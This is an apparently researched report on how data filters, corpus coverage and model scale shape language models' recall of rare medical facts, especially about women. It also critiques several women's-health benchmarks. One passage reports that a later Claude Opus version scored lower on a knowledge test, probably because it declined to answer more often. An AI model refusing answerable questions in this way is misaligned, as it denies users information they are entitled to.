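### Whether filters remove more women than men

The most direct comparison by sex is an experiment by Stranisci and Hardmeier. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, used software to find people's names, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. They then applied seven filters and measured how many mentions each removed. In their results, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

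| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Shutterstock blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| HateBase blocklist | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
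| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality classifier based on Reddit links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering makes women more underrepresented. That is true of the blocklists and toxicity classifiers, although Perspective's results for women and men were almost equal. The Shutterstock list removed Western women nearly twice as often as Western men. The two quality classifiers had the opposite effect and removed far more text.

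They set the quality classifiers aside because these do not reliably detect harmful text. The classifier based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had flagged, so its heavier removal of mentions of men can't be a side effect of removing harmful text. This is a fair reason to leave the classifiers out of a study of harm filters, but a model learns from whatever is left after all the filters have run. If a developer used both the Shutterstock list and the Reddit-based classifier, and the two acted independently, women's share of the mentions would rise from 21.5% to about 24.4%.

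Filtering can raise women's share of a corpus and still remove many mentions of them. In an average sample, the blocklist removed about 1,100 mentions of women, while the Reddit-based quality classifier removed about 9,100. For a rare fact, the number of surviving documents may matter more than women's share of the corpus, because a fact must appear several times in the training data for a model to learn it. By that measure, the classifier is a greater threat than the blocklist, even though it removes proportionally more mentions of men.

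The experiment probably understates the blocklist's effect on C4, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentence with the listed word, whereas C4's developers removed the whole page. But by far the largest imbalance in the table existed before any filtering, when nearly four in five of the people mentioned were men, partly because Wikidata has more entries for men.

These figures don't measure the loss of medical knowledge, because they count mentions of people with Wikidata entries. Those people are mostly well known, and the most common occupations in the samples were writer, politician, actor and singer. Among the removed mentions of Western women, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Removing all of these mentions might not affect what a corpus contains about endometriosis, and most of its pages on that condition could be removed without changing the figures.

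### Whether people agree with the filters

A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared four filters with three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use. Guardrails leave the training corpus unchanged, but they can block an answer, so a fact that the model has learned may not reach the user.

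Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. These figures are therefore not directly comparable with the 4.2% and 2.3% in the earlier experiment. If the filters had flagged 100 of 10,000 sentences about women and 100 of 10,000 about men, the Shutterstock list could have flagged 61 of the first hundred and 47 of the second, with no difference in how often the two sexes were flagged overall. The result mainly shows that when a sentence is flagged, sexual vocabulary is more often the reason if the sentence mentions women than if it mentions men.

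All three guardrails also flagged women more often within this set. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 30.1% of the sentences about women and 19.4% of those about men, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 56.5% and 42.1%. Although guardrails can read context and the Shutterstock list is only a list of words, two of them flagged many of the same sentences as the list. Their agreement with it was fairly good, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

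To see whether people would make the same choices, Stranisci and colleagues gave 500 sentences to two linguistics students, a woman and a man. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guardrails flagged. For example, the toxicity classifier used for Dolma, an open corpus, had flagged a sentence describing how a doctor scrapes rough skin to examine a wart. One student wanted to keep it because removing it would deprive people with warts of health information.

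Those percentages probably overstate how often filters are wrong. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, which are likely to be harder cases. They also asked the students to consider the harm of removing each sentence as well as the harm of keeping it, which may have made the students more lenient. Two students are too few to represent readers in general, and these two disagreed on 15% of their decisions. Even so, the filters would have to be much more accurate on ordinary text for their mistakes not to matter.

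### What remains after filtering

Counting what a finished corpus contains can also reveal gaps. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) searched RedPajama for mentions of 18 diseases and checked whether words for women or men appeared within 50 words on either side. Such a word appeared near 43% of the mentions, and it was female in 43.6% of those cases and male in 56.4%.

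Women make up 50.9% of the US population, so the overall figure suggests a moderate tilt towards men. But that figure depends on which diseases the researchers chose, and diseases don't affect the sexes equally. Comparing the mentions of each sex near a disease with its real prevalence in that sex is more informative, and the results were mixed. Female words were too rare near rheumatoid arthritis and too common near HIV/AIDS. If the only problem were that people write less about women, female words should be too rare near most diseases.

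The method also counts gendered words that don't refer to patients. Hansen and colleagues point out that "He discovered ovarian cancer" would count as a link between ovarian cancer and men. Since men wrote and led much of the older research, mistakes like this could account for part of the male majority.

The 57% of mentions with no word for either sex nearby may be more relevant to the male default. They include statements that Tarn disease begins with numb fingers, as well as statements that are equally true of women and men. Counting words can't separate the two, so researchers would have to select particular medical facts, check whether they hold for women, and search the corpus for documents that state them correctly.

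Developers can avoid some of the problems of web filters by building a corpus from medical sources. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, describe one such corpus, HC4, which has 35.7 million documents and 89 billion tokens. They selected documents by language, licence, subject and length, not by searching for offensive words, so a paper on the clitoris should be as likely to be included as a paper on any other part of the body.

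More than 99% of HC4 consists of research papers and abstracts, so it inherits the research record's omissions more directly than a web corpus does. Its 9,377 clinical guidelines make up about 0.03% of the text, and its sources do not include patient forums. The team kept only articles whose licences allow commercial use, so HC4 lacks the full text of many subscription-only papers, although it may include their abstracts. Abstracts have little space for secondary results, so a trial's separate figures for women may appear only in a table in the full paper. In that case, a model trained on the abstract will learn the pooled result.

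To test how much the choice of corpus affects a model's behaviour, Maslenkova and colleagues also trained nine small models, using three designs and three corpora, with 89 billion tokens for each model. They gave the models cases of patients in pain and compared the likelihood of various prescriptions when the patient's sex was stated and when it was not. Most of the models became more likely to prescribe painkillers for both women and men when the sex was stated. However, two models of the GPT-2 design, one trained on the medical corpus HC4 and the other on general web text, became less likely to prescribe opioids for women. The other two designs did not show this reduction when trained on HC4. The models had fewer than 200 million parameters, and larger ones may behave differently, but here the direction of the bias depended on the model's design as well as its training text.

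## Training experiments on rare facts and scale

Larger models are more likely to learn facts that appear in only a few documents, although progress on the rarest facts is slow and depends on more than the number of documents. But if nobody has measured a fact, a larger model can at best make a better guess.

### Counting documents and deleting them

The best-known evidence that a model's recall of a fact depends on how many training documents mention it comes from trivia questions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software to tag every mention of a known person, place or thing in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, for example, they then counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

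Many such documents mention the poet and the city without giving his birthplace. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% were relevant but insufficient. About three in every ten documents counted therefore state the fact.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The number of documents that mentioned only Dante or only Florence predicted accuracy much less well, and it did not predict accuracy at all when the two names rarely appeared together. By the same logic, a model can learn little about one aspect of endometriosis even when its training corpus has many pages on the condition.

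The correlation might have arisen because obscure questions are harder. To check, Kandpal and colleagues looked at people's scores on one of the question sets and found that they did best on the questions with the fewest documents. But these people had the relevant text in front of them, so their scores show only that the obscure questions were easy to answer from the text, not that the answers were easy to remember.

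Kandpal and colleagues found stronger evidence in a retraining experiment. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, the web corpus that Google cleaned with a blocklist. They then grouped questions by their number of relevant documents, picked 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions with few, because the first model was already very inaccurate on them. The second model also had less training data, since the deletions removed about 30% of C4, but this made it only slightly worse overall and probably explains little of the drop.

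Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts as well as people do. They took questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, plotted the accuracy of BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size, and extended the line. It reached human accuracy at more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, over five million times the size of BLOOM-176B. The paper's introduction gives one quadrillion parameters, a thousand times fewer. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because the largest BLOOM model was only about 300 times the size of the smallest.

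Collecting more text did not look promising either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora that different teams had assembled in different ways, and found that the same facts were common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Another general web corpus would therefore mostly add pages on subjects that are already well covered.

Models did far better when given the right Wikipedia passage along with the question, especially on rare facts. An ordinary keyword search that supplied three paragraphs also improved accuracy at every level of rarity, although the search itself was slightly less successful for rare facts.

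### Rare facts in the models of 2026

The largest models now recall many obscure facts, and a model's size is still the best predictor of how many it recalls. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li tested 201 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score.

Part of that relationship is built into the test. Li sorted the questions by the smallest of six models to answer each one correctly, and dropped about 15% of them because a larger model had failed where a smaller one had succeeded. This procedure favours questions that larger models get right. But scores on SimpleQA, a separate factual benchmark, follow size almost as closely, although that comparison covers only ten models.

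Newer models did not score noticeably higher on rare facts than older models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated gain at a fixed size was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark that relies heavily on reasoning, the gain was about two points a month. Better training methods have evidently made models of a given size much better at reasoning without giving them many more rare facts.

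On the most obscure tier of questions, the strongest models scored about 22–28% and the typical model about 8%, and some correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The questions mostly concern institutions, places and computer scientists, so these percentages do not apply to gynaecology. Refusals also lower the scores. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, probably because the later version declined to answer more often.

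A model can be familiar with a subject and still lack a particular fact about it. For the best-known places and institutions in Li's test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Fame helped models learn the names much more than the dates. Similarly, models may learn a lot about hot flushes and very little about drug doses from the growing amount of text about menopause.

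*Predictable Confabulations* has the closest evidence on how the size of a research record affects recall. In its experiments, 38 models each listed ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from broad fields with millions of published works to narrow ones with fewer than 50. A program then checked the references against bibliographic databases. For 16 of the models, the results fitted this curve:

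quality = σ(α log<sub>10</sub> P + β log<sub>10</sub> S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated the three constants from the data. Model size and the number of works together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

The formula implies that a larger model can compensate for a smaller literature. On the steep part of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised the score by about 0.22 in Meta's Llama family, while ten times as many published works raised it by about 0.08 across all the families. A model about 2.3 times as large would therefore make up for a literature one-tenth the size. This is encouraging for neglected subjects, but the test was fairly easy because each model chose its own references and could list the most famous papers. The score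 also doesn't measure whether those papers examined women separately.

Larger models are also better at giving more than one answer when a question has several. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on obscure facts for which sources give different answers. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave a complete answer 5.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.4% for the best model with more than a trillion. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 2-billion-parameter model gave no correct answer to 81% of the questions, compared with 8.5% for the 397-billion-parameter model. The larger model still gave a complete answer to only 32%.

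Incomplete answers of this kind can reflect the male default and still pass a test. For example, a model that gives numb fingers as the first sign of Tarn disease leaves out the first sign that most women have, but a test that accepts any documented answer would mark it correct.

Calderon and colleagues found that larger models stored more facts but did not necessarily become better at recalling the ones they had stored. The models had particular trouble when a question reversed the order of the source text. For example, an article may say that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, while the question asks which band played its first concert there. Models often failed to produce such answers but could pick them out of a multiple-choice list. Medical texts usually name a disease and then list its symptoms, whereas a patient starts with the symptoms. A model that can describe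 Tarn disease correctly might therefore fail to suggest it to a woman with vulvar pain.

### Why a document count is not enough

Models learn a fact much more reliably when different documents put it in different words. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

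With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. With five biographies per person, each in different words and with the sentences in a different order, they answered 96.6%. A larger model still failed after going through the single biographies 1,350 times. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the inside of the models and found that those trained on single biographies had tied a person's employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the person's name. A question that contained only the name therefore did not bring up the employer.

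Forty websites that copy the same abstract add only one wording to the corpus. The four papers on women with Tarn disease would be more useful to a model if clinics, teachers and patients had explained the finding in their own words. This makes omissions from textbooks more serious, because lecture notes and quizzes based on the textbooks would have supplied some of those rewordings.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people improved the models' answers about people who had only one biography. Good coverage of common diseases might likewise help a model learn facts about obscure ones, but this experiment used only invented biographies.

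How much a model learns about a subject also depends on the subject's share of the training text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text in different proportions. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 30% of the text or less, but reached about 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost none of them when biographies made up 20% of the text.

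Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing a model to someone packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, and training uses it for whatever reduces prediction errors the most. When the biographies are a small part of the text, the model gains more by getting slightly better at predicting everything else. Their theory says that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls with its capacity M:

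f<sub>threshold</sub> ∝ 1 / M<sup>α+1</sup>

Here α measures how quickly the model's errors on web text fall as the model grows. In the experiments, the whole exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts that were roughly 14 times as rare.

The theory also correctly predicts that a model may learn more if some of the facts are removed from its training data. When Gu and colleagues discarded 44% of the biographies and showed the model the rest more often, accuracy rose from near zero to about 40%. When they discarded only 37.5%, accuracy stayed near zero.

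These thresholds are far higher than any that would apply to a leading commercial model, because the experimental models were tiny and had to learn millions of unrelated facts. Gu and colleagues found a similar relationship between model size and fact frequency in larger open models, using Wikipedia page visits as a rough measure of frequency. They expect the threshold to be less sharp for natural text, where some facts are easier to learn than others.

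The threshold makes experiments with small models a poor guide to large ones. Clinical guidelines make up only about 0.03% of HC4, the medical corpus that Maslenkova and colleagues built. A small model might learn almost none of the facts found only in the guidelines, which might lead its developer to conclude wrongly that the guidelines are useless for training a large model.

A model can also get a rare fact wrong because it resembles a more common one. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of statements that shared most of their words but had different endings, with one statement in each pair appearing more often than the other. They measured how often a model gave the common ending when the rarer one was correct. This error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of common to rare statements, which ranged from 2:1 to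 100:1. It also rose when the words that distinguished the statements made up a smaller part of the sentence.

Both conditions apply to Tarn disease. In the version of the example with 60 documents on the women's symptom, the ratio is 4,000 to 60, or about 67:1. In the sentence "The first sign of Tarn disease in women is", only one of the nine words, "women", indicates that the usual answer is wrong. The match with the experiment isn't exact, because the 4,000 documents don't specify sex.

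Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models made more of these errors, which seems to conflict with the evidence that larger models recall more rare facts. The most likely explanation is that the researchers trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on fewer than 20 million tokens of artificial text, whereas developers normally use trillions of tokens. The effect of relative frequency is better supported, since Zhang and colleagues also saw it in OLMo, an open model trained on a natural corpus.

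For very obscure subjects, guessing may be a bigger problem than overshadowing. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted Llama-3-8B's answers by how well known the subject was. For the least-known subjects, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were errors based on a real association with the subject, and 94% were errors with no such basis. For the best-known subjects, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. An 8-billion-parameter model might therefore repeat a male default about heart attacks but guess about Tarn disease. Its guess may still be something familiar, because *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that models' wrong answers tend to be better known than the right ones, or more strongly associated with the question.

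### Estimating errors from facts seen once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that some models will invent facts even if everything in their training text is true. The proof uses the Good–Turing estimate, a method for working out how much a sample has missed. If many facts in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others.

Suppose a corpus contains a million forum statements, each saying that a particular person had a particular symptom on a particular day. Of these, 200,000 report something that appears nowhere else. The other 800,000 come from 80,000 facts that people copied or quoted, so that each appears ten times. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of facts seen once divided by the total number of statements:

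200,000 / 1,000,000 = 20%

One more statement from the same forums would have about a 20% chance of reporting something new. This estimate is much lower than the share of the 280,000 different facts that appear only once, which is 71%, because it is based on a total that includes repeats.

In the simplest version of Kalai and Vempala's result, the following limit holds with a probability of at least 99%:

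error rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

The number of statements is n. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies in the source. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. If the model's miscalibration is 0.02 and there are 10,000 possible false statements for every true one, the limit is 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.03 − 0.007, so at least about 14% of the statements of this kind that the model writes will be false.

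The result depends on the assumptions that the training text contains no errors and that the model writes freely, without a question to answer. The facts must also be arbitrary, so that they can't be worked out from other facts, and all the statements missing from the corpus must be about equally likely to be true. Most importantly, the model has to be reasonably well calibrated. Pretraining tends to make models calibrated, but later training often changes this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". It points out that a model can avoid inventing facts by answering only a fixed set of questions and declining the rest, but it would not be calibrated.

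*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested this trade-off by making a model less calibrated and shifting its probabilities towards facts it had learned well. The model invented fewer facts, but the same change would presumably make a model less likely to mention a rare fact it had learned.

The theory doesn't explain every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala note that most scholarly papers appear in several places, such as reference lists, indexes and their authors' web pages, so few should appear only once in the training data. They suggest that models invent references partly because they lack the capacity to store the real ones. The better recall of larger models in *Predictable Confabulations* is consistent with this.

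Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied models that sometimes produce statements absent from their training text. They proved that, under similar assumptions, such models will almost certainly produce some false statements, and that adding more training text cannot prevent this as long as the models keep producing statements absent from it. A model that never produced such statements could not propose anything new.

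Das and Srivastava also explain that a "fact" in this theory is any statement that belongs to the source of the corpus, whether or not it is true. The Good–Turing estimate can therefore measure how much of a source is missing from the corpus, but not what its writers never found out. If researchers have studied Tarn disease only in men, 4,000 documents repeat the same first sign and none contains a fact that appears only once. The estimated error rate is then zero, although the answer is wrong for most women. A model that correctly guessed vulvar pain as the first sign in women would count as having hallucinated, because that statement is not in the source.

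### Facts that no document states

Adding parameters to a model cannot replace a missing measurement. If nobody had counted the nerve fibres in the human clitoris, the same documents could exist whether the average was 6,000 or 10,000. A model trained in the same way on those documents would give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one. A model trained before the first human count in 2023 would probably have answered 8,000, the figure that writers had taken from a study of cows.

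The argument does not apply to mathematics. If a theorem follows from a set of axioms, it follows from them in every possible world. Even if no document contains a proof, a model may be able to work one out from definitions and results it has learned. In 2026, AI models proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, and computers checked many of the proofs step by step. Scale probably helps with such problems, because a larger model, or one with more time to reason, can search through more possible arguments.

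Reasoning can also narrow down a measurement. If a model knows only that a university was founded between 1500 and 2025, knowledge of local history might let it rule out most of the roughly 500 possible years. For the clitoris, a model could compare related nerves in other animals and conclude that the number of nerve fibres is probably in the thousands. It could not work out which of the two human estimates, about 10,280 and 6,270, is closer to the average.

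*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that reasoning before answering raised scores by an average of only 2.3 percentage points across 30 pairs of models. The benefit was greatest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the most obscure. Even the most obscure facts in the tests are on record somewhere, so reasoning is even less likely to produce a precise figure that nobody has measured.

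Many sex differences fall between these extremes, because no paper reports the difference but several contain clues to it. This can happen, for example, with three hypothetical trials of Tarn disease, none of which gives separate results for women and men.

| Trial | Share of participants who were women | Numb fingers as the first sign |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 55% |
| C | 80% | 40% |

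Trial A alone gives no information about a sex difference. Together, the trials show that the symptom rate falls by 15 percentage points for every 30-point rise in the share of women. Extending this trend gives a rate of 80% for a trial with only men and 30% for a trial with only women. A model or a person could therefore estimate both figures even though no document states them.

Real papers often contain the information for this kind of estimate. Nearly all of the 100 Canadian trials described earlier stated the sex of the participants, although very few published separate data for each sex. A model would also have to recall the results of several little-known trials. If it had an independent 60% chance of recalling each of three trials correctly, it would recall all three only about 22% of the time. Letting the model retrieve and read the papers would make this easier.

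Even with the right numbers, the estimate could be wrong if, for example, Trial C recruited patients through a gynaecology clinic, where women with vulvar pain are more likely to go. The line would then exaggerate the difference between women and men. Statisticians call this mistake, drawing conclusions about individuals from differences between groups, the ecological fallacy. A larger model might be better at detecting the problem, but it can't correct for it if the papers don't describe how the trials recruited patients.

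Calderon and colleagues likewise warn that a model's correct answers about facts it has not stored are less reliable, because they may be educated guesses. They add that relying on such answers may encourage hallucination. The teams that ran the three Tarn disease trials could check the estimate directly, since their files should record each participant's sex and first symptom.

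## Tests of models written by clinicians

Clinicians have tested how well models answer medical questions about women by writing questions, putting them to models and marking the answers. Experiments with trivia questions and invented biographies show how models learn rare facts, but they do not measure how well models answer these medical questions. The models made many mistakes in the clinicians' tests, but it is much less clear whether gaps in the research record caused them.

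### The Women's Health Benchmark

Lumos AI, a firm that helps companies evaluate their models, published the best-known of these tests in December 2025. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* describes how 17 experts (six physicians, five pharmacists, five researchers and a nurse practitioner) spent six weeks writing questions about situations in which women's care may differ from men's. They wrote some questions as a patient would ask them, some as a clinician would, and a few about evidence or policy.

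Each question went to one of 13 models at random. The expert, who did not know which model had answered, then accepted or rejected the answer. Experts had to explain each rejection in a few sentences, with a supporting source where possible.

The benchmark consists of 96 of the 345 questions. All 13 models answered all 96, and one evaluator with a doctorate in clinical sciences marked the 1,248 answers. The evaluator checked only whether an answer contained the error that the expert had found in the first model's answer, and about 60% of the answers did.

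GPT-5 had the highest share of answers approved, at 53.1%, and Ministral-8B had the lowest, at 27.1%. The nine models that Lumos AI classed as large averaged 44%, and the four it classed as small averaged 34%. That fits the evidence that larger models recall more facts, but the two groups overlap. Claude Opus 4, in the large group, failed 63 questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 Mini, both in the small group, failed 59 each. The models also differ in age and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Because only one person marked the answers, there is no way to tell how often another clinician would have disagreed.

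### Why 60% is not an everyday error rate

Lumos AI kept only questions that a model had already failed and left out the other 249, about 72% of the total. The 60% is therefore roughly the chance that a model will fail a question that one of the 13 models has already failed.

The first round comes closer to an ordinary error rate, with 96 failures in 345 questions, or 28%. But the paper also reports that the experts submitted 143 errors and that internal reviewers approved 96 of them. If all 143 came from the 345 questions, the experts rejected 41% of the answers. Yet the paper reports that the experts classified the remaining 249 answers as correct, and those would have to include the 47 that the reviewers removed. The reviewers discarded duplicates, questions that were not specific to women, and objections that did not identify a factual or clinically important error. Some of those 47 answers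 may have been acceptable, so the true first-round rate is probably between 28% and 41%.

Even that range applies only to questions that experts wrote to find flaws in models. In the news report *AI chatbots miss urgent issues in queries about women's health*, Jonathan Chen of Stanford University said he "wouldn't hang on the 60 per cent number", because the sample was small and did not represent what patients or doctors usually ask. But the 60% may be too low in one respect, because an answer that avoided the original error but made a different one counted as correct.

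The figure shows that models tend to fail the same questions. If their failures were unrelated, models would fail about 28% of the questions that another model had failed, which is their average failure rate across all questions. Similar training text could explain the overlap, since Kandpal and colleagues found that the same facts were rare in five corpora. But the questions may have been hard, or the experts' standards too strict.

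The paper's example shows that a failed question does not always reveal a gap in knowledge. A patient arrives with fluid in her lungs, and a Doppler examination picks up two heart tones, the second from a fetus. The question asks which ACE inhibitor, a type of blood pressure drug, to give and at what dose. The model recommended one and a dose, but also listed pregnancy among the reasons to avoid it. The expert rejected the answer because ACE inhibitors can harm a fetus and the model had not taken the pregnancy into account. The mistake could have been serious, but the model evidently had the relevant fact. It failed to work out that the patient was pregnant, so more research on women would not necessarily have helped.

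The results by specialty don't clearly point to missing research either. Models failed 56.7% of the time in obstetrics and gynaecology, the lowest rate of the five specialties, and 67.8% of the time in oncology. If a shortage of writing about female organs were the main problem, gynaecology should have been among the worst. A male default could still explain errors in the other specialties, but the samples are too small to tell. The highest failure rate, 76.9% in neurology, is based on only three questions.

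### WHBench

A second test, *WHBench*, has almost the same name. Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) used it to test 22 models on 47 scenarios, three times each. They designed the scenarios to expose particular mistakes, such as outdated advice or a wrong dose, but did not select ones that a model had already failed. Clinicians wrote the reference answers.

A model judge marked each answer against 23 criteria, including accuracy, completeness, safety and uncertainty, with extra penalties for unsafe advice. The best model scored 72.1%, and no other model reached 70%. An accurate answer could lose marks for being incomplete or poorly explained, so the best model's score does not mean that 28% of its answers were wrong.

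Newer models did much better than older ones. GPT-4o scored 44.6%, GPT-4.1 scored 51.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 66.8%. Maurya and colleagues ran all the tests in March 2026, so their results do not cover models released later that year. None of the other tests described here covers the leading models of late 2026 either. Those models would probably score higher, but how much higher is unknown.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main judge, and GPT-5.4 marked answers as a check. The usual measure of agreement between two judges is Cohen's kappa:

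κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table shows how well the two judges agreed. The chance column is calculated from the other two.

| | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall label (correct, partly correct or incorrect) | 51.6% | 36% | 0.238 |
| Following instructions | 85.7% | 60% | 0.641 |
| Completeness | 75.1% | 50% | 0.501 |
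| Adherence to guidelines | 72.6% | 50% | 0.448 |
| Handling of uncertainty | 72.8% | 66% | 0.190 |
| Equity | 91.7% | 90% | 0.153 |

The judges disagreed on the overall label for almost half of the answers, so the share counted as fully correct depends heavily on the judge. They agreed much more on the order of the models (rank correlation 0.916). This is possible because many disagreements about single answers cancel out when averaged over each model's 141 answers.

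### Doubts about the WHBench results

Claude models got the top scores, and the main judge was also a Claude model, which may give higher scores to answers written in a style like its own. The high rank correlation is some evidence against this but does not rule it out. If GPT-5.4 had moved two Claude models from first and second place to fifth and sixth, and otherwise kept the same order, the correlation across 22 models would still be 0.97. GPT-5.4 may also favour OpenAI's models, so a panel of clinicians would be a better check.

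Maurya and colleagues asked the models for doses, thresholds, guidelines, levels of certainty and warnings about emergencies, but limited each answer to 4,096 tokens. Some models write out long reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning counted towards the limit, their answers may have been cut short and lost marks for completeness, even if the models could have supplied the missing information.

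Models also lost marks for not discussing social causes of ill health, such as poor access to care, which the instructions did not mention. Depending on the model, only 0.7–19.1% of answers met this criterion. The subject has little to do with some of the scenarios, such as whether heat from a laptop affects female fertility. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how often models raise the subject unprompted than of what they know about it.

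Maurya and colleagues' least convincing conclusion is that medical fine-tuning, or extra training on medical material, does not yet help. They base it on Nemotron 70B's score of 39.3%. But the version they list, llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-instruct, appears to be a general-purpose model. It is based on the Llama 3.1 family, yet it scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly six times its size. A fair test would compare a medical model with the same model before its medical training.

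Other evidence on specialised systems is mixed. heise's *Medicine* reports that general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, in all three parts of a study. Safwan, Karam and colleagues found the opposite with older general models in *Performance of large language models as an information resource*. OpenEvidence accurately answered all 15 questions from the study's clinicians, and Gemini 80% of them. Neither comparison isolates the effect of medical training, because the systems differ in many other ways.

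The choice of scenarios also limits how well WHBench can test knowledge of neglected subjects. Ten of the 47 scenarios concern fertility and six concern pregnancy. None covers vulvodynia, the anatomy of the clitoris or vulva, or drugs such as zolpidem that reach higher levels in women than in men. Only one, on bipolar disorder, is mainly about how a condition differs between the sexes. A model could therefore do well on WHBench and still have many of the gaps one would expect from audits of the medical record.

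### Whether models recognise emergencies

The two benchmarks seem to contradict each other on emergencies. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* calls missed urgency a universal weakness, but Maurya and colleagues found that models recognised urgency in 88.7–100% of cases.

The difference probably has more to do with the tests than with the models. Lumos AI had nine questions on urgency, each included because a model had already missed the urgency in it. Its results show that several models can overlook the same emergency. WHBench had only two scenarios meant to test for missed urgency, a fever after egg retrieval and severe pre-eclampsia (a dangerous complication of pregnancy). Its instructions also told the models to flag conditions that might be urgent, so its results suggest that models usually recognise an emergency when told to look for one.

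The errors that models repeated most often in the Lumos AI test were incorrect treatment advice (76.3% of the time) and outdated recommendations (69.2%), rather than missed urgency. Some of the marking may have been too strict. Chen objected that a model could fail for not immediately suspecting pre-eclampsia when a woman had a headache after giving birth.

A small open model did much worse in a third test. For *HerHealthEval*, Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 concerns about periods, hormones and fertility in six ways each, including clinical, everyday and worried versions. They asked Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct whether each message called for a doctor or only routine care. Of the 174 English messages that called for a doctor, the model sent 71.8% to routine care.

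That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a program rather than a clinician classified messages as needing a doctor. The program looked for certain keywords in the answers that accompanied the original questions, so it might have labelled a minor complaint as needing a doctor if the answer suggested a consultation only as a precaution.

One error in the same study came from the training labels, not the research record. When Albattra and colleagues trained the model further in English, French and Arabic, it began sending 99.4% of the French and Arabic "see a doctor" cases to routine care. They traced this to the labelling program, which had searched the French and Arabic translations for English keywords. It rarely found any, so it labelled most of the cases routine. After they copied the labels from the English originals, the rate fell to 57.2% in French and 55.8% in Arabic. Someone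 who saw only the first model's answers might have blamed a lack of French and Arabic writing about women's health.

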